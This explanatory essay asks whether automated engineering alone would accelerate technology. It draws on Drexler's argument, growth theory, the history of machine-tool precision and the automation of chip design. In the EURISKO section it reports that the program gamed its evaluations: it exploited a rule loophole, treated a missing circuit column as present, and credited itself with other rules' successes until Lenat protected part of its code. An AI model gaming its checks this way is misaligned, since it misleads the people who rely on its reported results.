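# Would automated engineering by itself speed up technology as a whole? The argument and the record of tools that build tools

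## What is automated engineering, and what is claimed for it?

Automated engineering is the use of machines to generate, test and refine designs, while people set the goals and choose among the results. Engineers have drawn and checked their designs on computers for decades, and in a few fields, chiefly chip layout, software has also produced part of the design. In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Engines of Creation*, a book mostly about building things atom by atom, that this trend would eventually speed up technology in general. People are making the argument again now that AI systems do a growing share of engineering work. How far it holds depends on how much of the work behind a new product is design, and on what "speeding up" means.

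### From specification to use

Ullman's textbook chapter *Introduction to the Mechanical Design Process* divides a product's life into design, production and delivery, use, and end of life. During design, a firm picks a project, defines what the product must do, generates and compares concepts, and turns the chosen concept into something a factory can make. The designers then release manufacturing specifications and, apart from later changes, have no more direct part in the product. By then, their decisions have fixed much of its cost, its materials and how easily anyone can repair it. NASA divides its projects into more phases, from concept studies through preliminary design, final design and fabrication, and assembly and test, to operations and closeout. It expects engineers to hold a critical design review for each item before fabrication begins.

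Software can do some of these steps almost entirely and others hardly at all.

| Step | What happens | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | People decide what the product must do, at what cost and under which rules | Record and check requirements; the goals come from people |
| Design | Engineers propose concepts, then settle shapes, parts and materials | Draw and model the design, and in some fields generate it |
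| Simulation | Engineers calculate how the design responds to load, heat or current | Nearly all of it |
| Prototype | A workshop builds trial versions | Direct the machines that cut the parts |
| Test | Engineers run the prototype to learn how it performs and how it fails | Replace some physical tests with simulated ones |
| Manufacture | A factory makes and delivers the product | Control machines, and try out their instructions in advance |
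| Use | Customers operate, clean and maintain it | Collect data for the next design |

In practice, engineers go through these steps repeatedly. Tahera, Eckert and Earl (2015), in *Highlighting the Importance of Testing in the Product Development Process*, studied a diesel-engine maker with a capacity of up to 800,000 engines a year, and found that it repeated design, computer analysis and physical testing at least three times before release. The engineers first build a "mule", an engine that mixes old and new parts, to see whether a concept can deliver the required performance. They then test the chosen design for strength, stress and heat, and finally check durability, emissions and the effects of variation in production. A failure in one round means redesign in the next, and a change to one part can invalidate tests that neighbouring parts had already passed.

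Simulation replaces part of this. At a forklift maker in the same study, one product might come in 20 or 30 variants. The engineers build three or four, check the computer model against those trucks, and can then approve the whole range. Late in development, though, the firm still relies largely on physical tests. At the diesel company, a senior engineer estimated that design and engineering make up about 15% of the research and development cost of a new engine, material about 30% and testing about 55%. That is one person's estimate for one kind of engine, developed under tightening emissions law, and software firms would give very different numbers. Still, it is a reason not to treat "design" and "development" as the same thing.

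Specifying the problem is also difficult. A textbook formula gives the size of bolt needed to hold two steel sheets together under a given load. But if the task is simply to join the sheets, Ullman points out that the answer could be a bolt, a weld, glue, a fold, magnets or even bubble gum. Nobody can choose among these without knowing whether the joint must be taken apart, how hot it will get and what tools its makers have. Such design problems have many satisfactory answers and no clear best one. A machine that generates designs therefore has to get the missing criteria from somewhere, which is why the definition of automated engineering leaves the goals and the final choice to people.

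### Drexler's argument

Drexler described the design software of the 1980s as a spectrum. At one end, engineers used the screen as a drawing board. Farther along, programs described parts in three dimensions and calculated their response to heat, stress or electric current. Some also let engineers test instructions for a computer-controlled machine tool before using them. These uses are all called computer-aided design, or CAD. At the far end, the computer generated the design. Drexler's examples were silicon compilers, which turned a chip's specification into a detailed layout, and EURISKO, a Stanford program that revised its own rules of thumb as it worked.

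He expected the most automated kind of design to become more common. An engineer would type in goals and sketch a proposal, and the system would refine it, test it and show alternatives. More and more often the engineer would "simply propose goals and then sort among good solutions". Eventually, he thought, software would produce bold new designs without human help, and it would not really matter whether people called it intelligent.

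That indifference rests on a distinction between technical and social AI. Work on technical AI, which deals with the physical world, leads to automated engineering and scientific inquiry, while work on social AI, which deals with human minds, leads to machines that can pass for a person in conversation. Drexler thought technical AI would matter more to the pace of technology and might well come first, since a machine that talks convincingly has to mimic human knowledge as well as have knowledge of its own. The distinction is less clear now, because the systems that do engineering work are largely language models, which could hold a conversation well before they could do a day's programming. His argument still holds, because it requires only that AI have the technical ability, however that ability was developed.

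The argument itself has four steps:

1. Design is trial and selection. Engineers generate alternatives, test them and keep what works.
2. Machines can run that cycle faster than people can.
3. Better design tools help engineers build all other tools, including the next design tools.
4. Technology therefore moves faster towards the limits that natural law sets.

For the first step, Drexler drew on Herbert Simon, who described design as generating alternatives and then testing them against requirements and constraints. Edison, for example, carbonised materials including paper, bamboo and spider webs in his search for a lamp filament. Engineers now do much of this testing by calculation, where a failed design wastes no metal. Simon's account seems a fair description of engineering, although some of the selection happens at a test bench.

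Two pieces of evidence support the second step. One is finite element analysis, in which engineers divide a complicated shape such as an aircraft wing into simple pieces, apply the equations to each piece and assemble the results. The method is impractical by hand but became common once engineers had computers. The other is Drexler's calculation about hardware that nobody has built. Electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals, so he imagined a brainlike machine that would run a million times faster than a brain and complete a human engineer's year of design work every ten seconds. That machine depends on molecular assemblers, devices that would place atoms one by one. Drexler expected them within ten to fifty years, and after forty years nobody has built one. The second step doesn't depend on assemblers, because finite element analysis already supports it on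 a smaller scale.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. Drexler pointed to two precedents. Toolmakers used each set of metal tools to cut a better one, and computer engineers used existing machines to design and program the next ones. He argued that AI would be "the ultimate tool because it will help us build all possible tools". Tools do help to make their successors, but Drexler did not estimate how much sooner past successors arrived as a result. He also attributed the twentieth century's acceleration to growing wealth, education and population, as well as to better physical and intellectual tools. If all of these were rising together, we cannot tell from the historical record alone how much the tools contributed.

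Drexler predicted "a great upward leap" in which many fields would soon reach the limits of physical possibility and then stop advancing, rather than accelerate endlessly. He granted that experiments would slow the machines down, though less than one might expect. He also held that the end point was easier to foresee than the path or the pace, so the book is of limited use for settling a question about pace.

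### Three claims of rising strength

The claim that automated engineering would speed up technology can mean three things, and evidence for the weakest gives little support to the strongest. Let A be the level of technology and g its growth rate per year. As a baseline, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of growth theory, puts the growth of labour-augmenting technology, which makes each worker more productive, at about 2% a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution.

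The weakest claim is a one-off gain, in which A rises faster for a while and then its growth rate, g, returns to what it was. Suppose automated design leaves technology 20% better than it would otherwise have been, and growth then returns to its earlier 2% a year. The world would stay about nine years ahead of its old schedule permanently, which would be worth a great deal.

A stronger claim is that automated engineering would permanently raise the growth rate, g. If g rose from 2% to 3% and stayed there, technology would double every 23 years instead of every 35. After a century it would be about 19 times its starting level, compared with 7 times if g stayed at 2% and a little under 9 times with the one-off gain.

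The strongest claim is self-sustaining acceleration: g keeps rising as A rises, with no growth in outside inputs such as people or money. In the simple case where g is proportional to A, doubling the technology doubles the growth rate. Starting from 2% a year, the first doubling takes 25 years, the second twelve and a half, and the third a little over six. In this model, A becomes infinite in year 50. In practice something stops it first, possibly Drexler's limits of natural law. His "leap" is an example of self-sustaining acceleration until the plateau begins. If a design office finishes its drawings in half the time, that is evidence only of a one-off gain until someone shows that the next halving comes sooner.

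Two qualifiers change how demanding each claim is. "By itself" means that only engineering becomes automatic, while laboratories, factories, budgets and the number of researchers go on as they would have anyway. A one-off gain can meet this condition fairly easily. If design and engineering at the diesel company cost nothing, the same budget would pay for about 18% more engine programmes, even if simulation replaced no tests. A lasting rise in growth is harder to achieve under this condition, because the higher rate has to hold without ever-larger spending on everything outside the design office. Self-sustaining acceleration already rules out help from growing outside inputs, and "by itself" adds that faster design must close the feedback loop without automated laboratories and factories.

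Economic theory gives some reason to doubt this. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines build more machines, would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, but that automating research and development alone has ambiguous effects. Growth may accelerate if many automated researchers can usefully work in parallel, or it may stay bounded if research has constraints that adding researchers cannot remove. Design is only part of research and development, so the case for automating design alone is unlikely to be stronger.

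"Broadly" means across most fields of technology, including those where drawing up the design is a small part of the job. A one-off gain is broad if many fields each improve once, perhaps years apart. A lasting rise has to show in the average over all fields, so rapid growth in software cannot substitute for slow growth in medicines or power stations. For acceleration, the fast fields must also keep speeding up the slow ones. Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), review models in which this fails. There, essential tasks that are hard to improve hold back the whole economy, which economists call a Baumol effect, and growth can stay limited even when automation is nearly complete.

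The strongest claim now has prominent backers, at least for the field of AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems which improve AI could compress years of progress in the field into months or less. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic are among its co-authors. The paper is more cautious about technology as a whole. Even AI systems better than people at everything, it argues, may not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

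The question is pressing in 2026 because automation is moving quickly. In September, Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the AI company Anthropic estimated its own model, Claude, was leading 26% of its AI research and development. In February the share had been under 1%, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). To "lead" a task here means to do most of it from high-level instructions while people supervise. Claude also did the rating, and none of the work that Anthropic measured ran entirely without people.

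## How did machine tools come to make better machine tools?

A machine tool is a powered machine that shapes metal parts, including the parts of other machine tools. Drexler's older precedent for automated engineering was the way toolmakers used each set of tools to cut a better one. Precision got several hundred times better between the 1770s and the 1850s, which is surprising because a machine tool's errors carry over to the parts it cuts. A lathe with a bent bed cuts bent parts, and a second lathe built from those parts should have the same bend plus some new errors, so we would expect precision to get worse with each generation.

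### Watt's cylinder

James Watt worked out the main idea of his steam engine in 1765, but for ten years he could not build a full-sized one that held its steam. In *English and American Tool Builders*, Roe (1916) attributes much of the delay to the cylinders, which nobody could bore round. One 18-inch cylinder was three-eighths of an inch wider in one direction than in the other, and Watt packed the gaps around the piston with cork, oiled rags and old hats. The engineer John Smeaton designed a boring machine in 1769, but its cutter sat at the end of a long, thin bar with nothing to guide it, so it followed any crookedness already in the casting.

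In 1774 the ironmaster John Wilkinson made the boring bar heavier, ran it right through the cylinder and supported it at the far end. The cutter now slid along the bar, which guided it in a straight line. Two years later Watt's partner, Matthew Boulton, wrote that a 50-inch cylinder of Wilkinson's "does not err the thickness of an old shilling in any part".

Wilkinson built his machine on oak beams, at a time when machinists worked mostly with a hammer, a chisel and a file. It bored a more accurate hole than earlier machines because the accuracy depended mainly on one part, the bar, and a straight bar is much easier to make than the inside of a cylinder. Rough tools can make a more accurate machine partly because only the few parts that guide the cut have to be exact, and a good designer chooses guiding parts that people can already make well.

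### A screw that cuts better screws

Henry Maudslay, a London engineer, did something similar for the lathe. On most lathes of 1775, the turner held the cutting tool by hand. A slide-rest carries the tool along a straight metal guide, so the cut doesn't depend on how steady the turner's arm is. Cantrell and Cookson (2002), in *Henry Maudslay & the Pioneers of the Machine Age*, trace the device to the fifteenth century, although Maudslay often gets the credit for inventing it. They think he probably saw it on Dutch gun-boring mills at the Woolwich Arsenal before making his own version in 1794. His contribution was to build it solidly and drive it with an accurate screw.

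To cut a thread, the tool has to advance by the same distance at every turn of the work, and the part that advances it, the lead screw, is itself a thread. So it takes a good screw to make a good screw. Before Maudslay, mechanics mostly cut threads with file, chisel and hammer, and each nut fitted only its own bolt. Roe's chapter on Maudslay, reprinted in Today in Science History's *Henry Maudslay*, describes how he got started without a good screw:

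1. He mounted a smooth cylinder of wood, tin or brass so that it could turn, and pressed a crescent-shaped steel knife against it at a slight angle. As the cylinder turned, the angle of the knife made the cut travel steadily along it in a spiral, and a small tool deepened the groove.
2. He made hundreds of screws in this way and picked out the best.
3. A few years before 1800 he fitted the best ones as lead screws in a lathe, which could then cut threads in harder metal.
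4. By about 1800 he had linked the lead screw to the work through interchangeable gears, so that one good screw could produce many different threads.

The angle of the knife sets the spacing of the thread, so the first step needs no master screw. On a one-inch cylinder, a knife about 0.6 degrees off square gives 30 threads to the inch. Maudslay set the angle with a large graduated wheel, on which a small fraction of a degree is a visible distance.

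Maudslay's lathe of about 1800 could cut screws with finer threads than its own lead screw. The lead screw had 30 threads to the inch, and the lathe had 28 gear wheels with between 15 and 50 teeth. If a 25-tooth wheel turning with the work drives a 50-tooth wheel on the lead screw, the lead screw makes half a turn for each turn of the work. The tool then advances a sixtieth of an inch, so the new screw has 60 threads to the inch. If a 15-tooth wheel drives the 50-tooth wheel instead, the new screw has 100 threads to the inch, which matches the finest of the sample screws kept with the machine.

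A lathe copies the faults of its lead screw along with the thread, so Maudslay needed other ways to make the new screw better than the old one. He could keep only the best of several hundred attempts. He could also average out the faults with a long nut, which grips so many threads at once that a fault in any one of them hardly moves it. He cut one screw five feet long, with 50 threads to the inch, and gave it a nut that gripped 600 of them. If the faults are random, a nut of that length reduces their effect by a factor of about 24, the square root of 600. It doesn't correct a screw that is uniformly a little too long, an error a mechanic can detect only with a separate standard of length. Maudslay made the five-foot screw for dividing the scales of astronomical instruments, and it was far more accurate than any workshop needed.

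### Why it takes three plates

A slide-rest moves only as straight as the bed beneath it, so a good lathe needs flat surfaces, as do steam valves and printing presses. Working two iron plates against each other until they fit is not a reliable way to make them flat. The Science Museum Group points out in *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box* that two plates also fit if one bulges and the other is hollow.

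A third plate exposes the fault. *Turning and Mechanical Manipulation*, Holtzapffel's manual of the 1840s, gave the procedure for straight-edges, and it works the same way for plates. If plate A is hollow by 0.01 inch in the middle and plate B bulges by the same amount, they fit perfectly. The worker now fits a third plate, C, to A, so C also bulges by 0.01 inch. When B meets C, the two bulges touch in the middle and leave a gap of 0.02 inch at the edges, twice the error of either plate. The worker removes equal amounts from the middle of both until the gap seems to close, refits A to B, and then tries A against C. If a gap remains, the worker repeats the process. Holtzapffel expected three or four rounds to be enough for wooden straight-edges, and for metal ones he continued with finer files.

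Three plates are enough to rule out a bulge if every pair fits together. Suppose a, b and c are the heights of the bulges on the three plates, with a hollow counted as negative. Two plates fit when a + b = 0, so one can have a bulge of any height if the other has a matching hollow. All three pairs fit only when a + b = 0, b + c = 0 and a + c = 0. The first two equations make a equal to c, and the third then makes both zero, so b is zero too. Nobody needs a flat plate to begin with, because the plates are checked only against one another.

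The usual description of the method leaves out one fault that can survive it, a twist shared by all three plates. *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces* reproduces Jim Ash's demonstration of this with three sheets of paper, each with two opposite corners marked as high. When any two are placed face to face, the high corners of one meet the low corners of the other, so every pair fits. The remedy is to give one plate a quarter-turn and compare again, which brings high corners onto high corners.

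Joseph Whitworth, who worked for Maudslay in the 1820s and became the leading British toolmaker of his century, taught the method to the rest of the trade. He may not have originated it, since James Nasmyth, another of Maudslay's assistants, wrote that Maudslay's men already made plates in threes, and called it "a very old mechanical 'dodge'". Roe thinks Whitworth's own contribution was the way he finished the plates. Engineers had been grinding plates together with abrasive powder, but could not control where it cut. In 1840 Whitworth told the British Association that grinding was the wrong way to finish a plate. In his method, which Grace's Guide describes as using colouring matter and scraping, a worker smeared colour on one plate, pressed it against another to mark the high spots, and scraped them away by hand.

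The flattest surfaces in the best machines of the 1840s were scraped by hand, and no machine tool could match them. *The testing of plane surfaces*, a Royal Society paper of 1912, still held that the only way to make a true plane without copying an existing one was to work three surfaces together. Any of the three could then serve as the standard for making more, which was easier.

### How fast precision improved

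Measuring instruments combined screws and flat surfaces. Maudslay's bench micrometer used a screw with 100 threads to the inch to close two steel jaws on an object. A disc on the screw had 100 divisions, so each division stood for a ten-thousandth of an inch. His workmen called it the Lord Chancellor because it settled their disputes. The National Physical Laboratory tested it in 1918 and found small errors over short lengths, caused by springiness in the frame. Whitworth's measuring machine held a small metal piece between two parallel flat faces by friction alone, and the piece dropped when the faces moved apart by a tiny amount. In 1856 he showed the Institution of Mechanical Engineers one that could detect a difference of a millionth of an inch, though no one could then make a part that precisely. He said people in workshops found it easier to work to a ten-thousandth of an inch with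 his gauges than to a hundredth with a ruler.

For the period between Wilkinson and Whitworth, The Henry Ford's *Maudslay Production Lathe, circa 1800* puts the accuracy of the oldest surviving precision lathe of industrial size at several thousandths of an inch. Boulton didn't say how thick an old shilling was, but the coin's weight and width imply about 0.04 inch.

| Date | Work or instrument | Error, or smallest difference measured | Source |
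|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1774 | Watt's 18-inch cylinder | 0.375 inch out of round | Roe |
| 1776 | Wilkinson's 50-inch cylinder | A shilling's thickness, about 0.04 inch | Roe |
| About 1800 | Maudslay's production lathe | Several thousandths of an inch | The Henry Ford |
| By 1831 | Maudslay's bench micrometer | 0.0001 inch on the scale | Cantrell and Cookson |
| 1856 | Workshops using Whitworth's gauges | 0.0001 inch | Roe |
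| 1856 | Whitworth's measuring machine | 0.000001 inch detected | Roe |

Excluding measuring instruments, the error in finished work fell from about 0.04 inch in 1776 to 0.0001 inch in 1856, a factor of 400 in 80 years, or a halving about every nine years. If the improvement had been accelerating, each halving should have taken less time than the one before. But if we take "several thousandths" as five, the error halved about every eight years up to 1800 and about every ten years after that. These numbers are rough, and comparing a 50-inch casting with much smaller parts probably exaggerates the improvement. We can't rule out a modest acceleration from them, but they show no sign of one. The fastest improvement in the table, from Watt's cylinder to Wilkinson's, came from a better arrangement of the boring bar, before any of Maudslay's or Whitworth's tools existed.

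### Guns, sewing machines and bicycles

According to Roe, the rapid advance of the English toolmakers stopped around 1850, when they had the best tools in the world, and most of the progress of the next fifty years came from the United States. This is evidence against the idea that good tools are enough to produce better ones.

The economist Nathan Rosenberg attributed the American success to customers as much as to tools. In *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (1963), he noted that until about 1840 American machine builders made many kinds of products for nearby buyers. He quoted Karl Marx's remark in *Capital* (1867) that there were steam engines before any workers specialized in making them, just as men "wore clothes before there were such people as tailors". Marx also argued in *Capital* that modern industry could not support itself until it began to "construct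 machines by machines".

Rosenberg called what happened next technological convergence. Rifles, sewing machines and bicycles have different uses, but their manufacturers faced much the same problem of cutting large numbers of small metal parts to close limits. A toolmaker who had solved that problem for one industry could therefore sell the solution to another. Arms makers were early users of the milling machine, which cuts metal with a rotating toothed wheel, and of the turret lathe, which carries several tools on a revolving head so that the operator can use them in turn. Both then spread to other industries. Bicycles needed ball bearings, and only grinding could make hardened balls round and uniform enough. Toolmakers also developed new turret lathes to form bicycle hubs, and locomotive builders later used them for crankpins. Albert Pope even made his first Columbia bicycles, in 1878,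 in a corner of a sewing-machine factory in Hartford, Connecticut.

Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT*, applies Rosenberg's ideas to computing. He emphasises the pool of knowledge that competing suppliers build up as they learn from their customers' problems.

Brown and Sharpe, of Providence, Rhode Island, is the best-documented example. Thomson (2010), in *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*, found that Joseph Brown tried to specialise in machine tools in the 1830s, but there were too few buyers, so he made clocks. In the late 1850s his firm began mass-producing a sewing machine, and it developed most of its important tools to solve problems in its own factory or a neighbour's. During the Civil War Frederick Howe, who ran a rifle works in the same city, asked Brown to build turret lathes. Brown improved the design and used the lathes for sewing machines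 too. Howe also complained that workers were making twist drills by hand, and Brown responded with the universal milling machine, first sold in 1862. In the mid-1870s the head of the sewing-machine department convinced Brown, correctly, that a machine for grinding straight and tapered parts would sell widely.

Brown and Sharpe's order books also show roughly how much of its output went back into toolmaking. McDougall (1966), in *Machine Tool Output, 1861–1910*, went through records of 23,658 tools that the company shipped between 1861 and 1905. Among the machines up to 1904 whose buyers he could assign to an industry, about 11% went to other makers of machine tools. At Bullard, a Connecticut firm that made larger machines, the share up to 1910 was about 13%. McDougall could not assign 38% of Brown and Sharpe's machines, and the figures leave out tools that the company built for its own use,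 so the true share could be a good deal higher or lower. Even so, most of the income that supported the making of better tools probably came from buyers in other industries.

Those customers changed quickly. Arms makers bought half of the 201 machines that Brown and Sharpe shipped up to the end of 1864. Bicycle makers bought 267 machines in 1895–99 but only 78 in the next five years, after their market weakened. Over the same two periods, shipments to car makers rose from 55 to 268. A specialised toolmaker could survive the end of a bicycle boom and use what it had learned to make machines for the car industry.

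Employees who left Brown and Sharpe carried the knowledge further. Thomson followed 106 prominent workers at the company and found that almost 70% left. Those who moved worked at 91 other firms, including rival toolmakers and the car maker Cadillac. After joining Brown and Sharpe, the 106 workers took out 872 patents, only a fifth of which went to the company.

### What the loop needed from outside

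Better machine tools depended first on skilled people. Roe attributes part of the rapid progress before 1850 to experience passing from one workshop to the next: Maudslay had worked for the lock-maker Joseph Bramah, Joseph Clement worked for Bramah and then Maudslay, and Whitworth worked for Maudslay and Clement. Cantrell and Cookson add that print could not keep up with engineering knowledge, so young mechanics learned by travelling. Some of what they passed on, such as standards for screw threads, was not built into the machines. Any of several threads would have worked, so a better lathe could not have settled which to use. Maudslay standardised threads within his own works and Clement took the idea further. Whitworth then collected bolts from workshops across England, worked out the average thread, and persuaded his competitors to adopt it. It was in general use by 1860.

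Better machine tools also depended on better metal. Cantrell and Cookson report that improved steels had raised cutting speeds to 40 feet a minute by the end of the nineteenth century, to 60 a decade later and eventually to 80. Metal producers in turn depended on machine tools. Wilkinson's boring mill made Watt's engine practical, and Wilkinson ordered the first engine from Boulton and Watt's works to blow air into his furnaces. Maudslay likewise installed three of his own steam engines in his factory between 1815 and 1825. The cycle of improvement in tools therefore also depended on ironworks and engine shops, and a delay in either could slow it.

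At very high precision, even the temperature of the room affects the work. *The Global History of Machine Tools*, from the Centre for History and Economics, describes Swiss workshops of the 1940s that made parts for their most exact boring machines in temperature-controlled rooms. Automatic machines cut the parts with no one present, because body heat would have distorted the work.

The spread of better machine tools also depended on demand. Around 1800 Maudslay began building a set of more than forty machines that made ships' pulley blocks at the Portsmouth naval dockyard. Roe describes them as a brilliant success that had little or no influence on the rest of British manufacturing for two generations. In 1855 Britain bought machinery from the United States to make rifles with interchangeable parts, a method already in use at Portsmouth. The tools had been available for decades, but few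 other British manufacturers had wanted to make thousands of identical things.

The American sales figures are similar. Brown and Sharpe introduced its universal milling machine in 1862 but did not ship its thousandth machine tool of any kind until 1875, and sewing machines brought in more money than tools did until 1885. More than half of the tools it shipped in the 44 years these figures cover were shipped after 1898. McDougall concludes that light machine tools were not important in quantity during the first phase of American industrialisation. Demand rose sharply in the 1890s, when makers of electrical equipment, cash registers and bicycles started buying.

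Watt's steam engine is a clear case of tools setting the pace rather than following demand. He had a design and a use for it, but his cylinders leaked for ten years because he could not get a good one made. In America, making tools also seems to have taught people things that helped them invent more. Thomson found that the four leading toolmaking states had 29% of the country's machinery workers in the early twentieth century but 44% of its patents for metal-cutting lathes.

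But for most of the period, improvements in the tools seem to have followed demand. Nasmyth, recalling Maudslay's micrometer, said that measuring to a thousandth of an inch went "quite beyond all the requirements of engineering mechanism", and it took decades for many customers to need such accuracy. Thomson's patent counts also support this. Between about 1850 and 1920, lathe patents rose roughly 21-fold, from 4.4 a year to 91.5, while the number of people making machinery in the United States rose 27-fold. Patents are a crude measure, and the later ones may have been worth more. Still, if each generation of lathes had made the next one easier to invent, patents per worker should have risen, but they fell by more than half between 1870 and 1920.

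## How much have computers sped up the design of computers?

Drexler's second precedent for automated engineering was the computer, which engineers have used to help design its successors since the 1950s. The feedback loop is more direct than for machine tools, because a faster chip runs the existing design software faster. By the chip industry's own estimate, a designer in 2011 could put about 300 times as much circuitry on a chip in a year as a designer in 1990. Most of that gain went into bigger chips. Chips did not improve faster than before, and the research behind them needed more and more people.

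### From hand-cut masks to logic synthesis

A factory builds a chip in layers and prints the pattern of each layer by shining light through a mask. The designers have to decide what the chip should do, find an arrangement of logic gates (small circuits that combine ones and zeros) that does it, turn the gates into transistors and wires, and draw the shapes for every mask. Intel's engineers did nearly all of this by hand for the 4004, the company's first microprocessor, in 1971. The chip had about 2,300 transistors, and people cut the mask patterns out of red plastic film with knives.

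Circuit simulation replaced some prototypes. Engineers used to check a circuit by wiring it from separate components, which behave differently from tiny transistors packed together on silicon. SPICE, a program that Laurence Nagel and Donald Pederson introduced at Berkeley in 1973, calculates a circuit's behaviour instead. It represents each component by an equation, finds the voltages at which the currents into every junction add up to zero, then advances the time by a tiny fraction of a second and solves again. The engineer still had to invent the circuit and decide what to test.

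Carver Mead of Caltech and Lynn Conway of Xerox then made the masks easier to draw. Each factory had its own long rulebook on how narrow a wire could be and how close it could run to its neighbour. In *Introduction to VLSI Systems* (1980), Mead and Conway wrote the rules as multiples of a single length, λ, set by the factory's precision. One common kind of wire had to be at least 2λ wide, which was 6 micrometres when λ was 3. If a better factory reduced λ to 1 micrometre, the same drawing would in principle still work, with wires 2 micrometres wide. Students could learn the rules in one course, and a program could check a drawing against them, though the rules themselves automated nothing. In 1979 Conway's group collected more than 80 designs from universities, had them made together, and returned packaged chips about a month after the submission deadline.

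Silicon compilers, which Drexler used as an example, went further and drew the layout. The user gave a short specification, with details such as how many bits the chip should handle at once and which registers it needed, and the program assembled the masks from blocks that it could stretch or repeat. This worked well for chips that fitted the compiler's template, but someone still had to write the template and choose a different one when the chip did not fit.

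Logic synthesis was more general, and the industry adopted it widely around 1990. An engineer writes a register-transfer description, which states what each register on the chip should receive at each tick of the clock. If the description includes adding two 32-bit numbers, the synthesis program chooses among many possible adding circuits, using a large, fast one only when a small one would be too slow. Other software then places the gates and routes the wires between them. Engineers still decided the chip's purpose and overall organisation, wrote the description, and checked that it meant what they intended. The work of checking grew, and by 2001 microprocessor teams had twice as many engineers checking designs as producing them, according to the design chapter of the chip industry's shared forecast, ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Design* (2001).

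### EURISKO and the invention of new circuits

All these tools helped engineers use kinds of circuit that had already been invented. In 1981 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, tried to automate the invention of new kinds. His program EURISKO stored its rules of thumb in the same format as its other knowledge, so a rule could revise other rules or itself. Under one rule, the program looked for more specialised versions of anything that was sometimes useful but sometimes wasted time. When EURISKO applied this rule to the rule itself, it produced several narrower rules, at least one of which was useful.

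The circuits were three-dimensional. James Gibbons, an electrical engineer at Stanford, had found a way to stack layers of transistors on top of one another, but nobody had much experience of designing for it. Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, wrote in 1982 that the limiting step was now design rather than fabrication. They ran three experiments:

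1. EURISKO combined regions of semiconductor and worked out how charge would move through them. It soon rediscovered the diode and two standard kinds of transistor. The researchers were not impressed, since they had chosen a vocabulary in which these devices were short expressions.
2. They switched to a simpler model in which a device was an arrangement of equal-sized tiles, and let the program search systematically. It found few useful designs, although a week-long run did produce a very compact memory circuit.
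3. They kept the tiles but let EURISKO use its rules of thumb. Almost at once, a rule that favoured symmetry led to a device of seven regions that computed two logical functions, NAND and OR, at the same time.

Gibbons made the third device in his laboratory in April 1982, and it worked. This is evidence that a program could contribute something new to hardware, although the researchers had changed the problem twice before the program succeeded. They did not measure how long an engineer would have taken to find the same device.

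Lenat did estimate his own share of a different success, the fleet EURISKO designed that won a national tournament of the war game Traveller in July 1981. Over about 1,300 hours of computer time, the program repeatedly varied a fleet, simulated a battle against the previous best, and turned the differences between winner and loser into new design rules. Every twelve hours or so, Lenat looked through the results, removed rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. In *EURISKO*, his 1983 account of the program, he put the credit at about 60% his and 40% the program's, and added that neither could have won alone. This is a rough judgement about one game, and we can't apply the percentages to the circuits. But the division of labour closely matches automated engineering as defined here, with a person choosing among the machine's results.

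The program was also very good at exploiting flaws in the tests used to judge its work. In the game, a hit on a ship's crew cut the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on each. The first hit left 100, which did no harm. Lenat was happy with this because he wanted to win the tournament, but the same behavior is a nuisance in chip design. EURISKO reported one memory circuit that worked only with an extra column of tiles. A bug that the program had introduced while trying to improve its own code made it treat that column as present. Another time, a rule earned almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of other rules' successes. Lenat had to put part of the code where the program could not change it.

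Lenat concluded that automated discovery works best in a field that people have hardly explored and where a program can simulate its experiments. Three-dimensional circuits met both conditions in 1981, but few branches of engineering do. Other people can now examine his program, EURISKO. White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, described finding the code in Stanford's public archives in 2023, and seveno4's *EURISKO* is a version that runs.

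### Where the 300-fold gain came from

In the 1990s chip companies worried that design was falling behind manufacturing. The National Academies' *Defining a Decade* (1997) put annual growth at about 60% for chip complexity and about 20% for designers' productivity. At those rates, a company would need 18 times as many designers after ten years to fill a chip. The industry consortium SEMATECH warned of a smaller gap that same year, 40% against 20%, which would still mean almost five times as many designers.

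Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, pointed out that the industry never felt the effects. This is partly because designers' productivity grew faster than 20% a year, at least by the roadmap's measure. The research firm Gartner Dataquest estimated that a designer completed 4,000 logic gates a year in 1990 and 91,000 in 2001, an increase of about 33% a year. A decade later, ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2011 Edition Design* (2011) extended the series to 1.2 million gates. It also listed an estimated gain for each improvement, and we can group these gains by kind and multiply them.

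| Kind of improvement | Introduced | Gates per designer multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| New software for layout, checking and higher-level modelling | 1993, 2001, 2003, 2005 | 5 |
| Engineers able to take a block all the way from description to layout | 1995 | 1.6 |
| Reuse of blocks that somebody had already designed | 1997, 1999, 2007 | 18.5 |
| Many identical processor cores on one chip | 2009 | 2 |
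| All of them together | 1990 to 2011 | 300 |

On these figures, reuse and repetition contributed much more than new software, which brought a fivefold gain over two decades, far less than 300-fold. A designer who adds a finished block of a million gates gets credit for a million gates, although the block was designed years before. The two sources can't be fully separated, because engineers need software to connect and check the blocks they reuse. The series also starts in 1990, so it leaves out whatever simulation and early logic synthesis had already contributed.

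The roadmap's best-known figures are its estimates of what a chip would have cost to design without the newer tools:

| Edition | Estimated hardware design cost | Without the newer tools | Tools left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $15 million | $342 million | 1993 to 2001 |
| 2009 | $15.7 million | About $1,800 million | 1993 to 2007 |
| 2011 | $25.7 million | About $7,708 million | 1993 to 2009 |

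The middle row comes from ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2009 Edition Design* (2009). All three chips were for portable consumer devices, but each was larger than the last.

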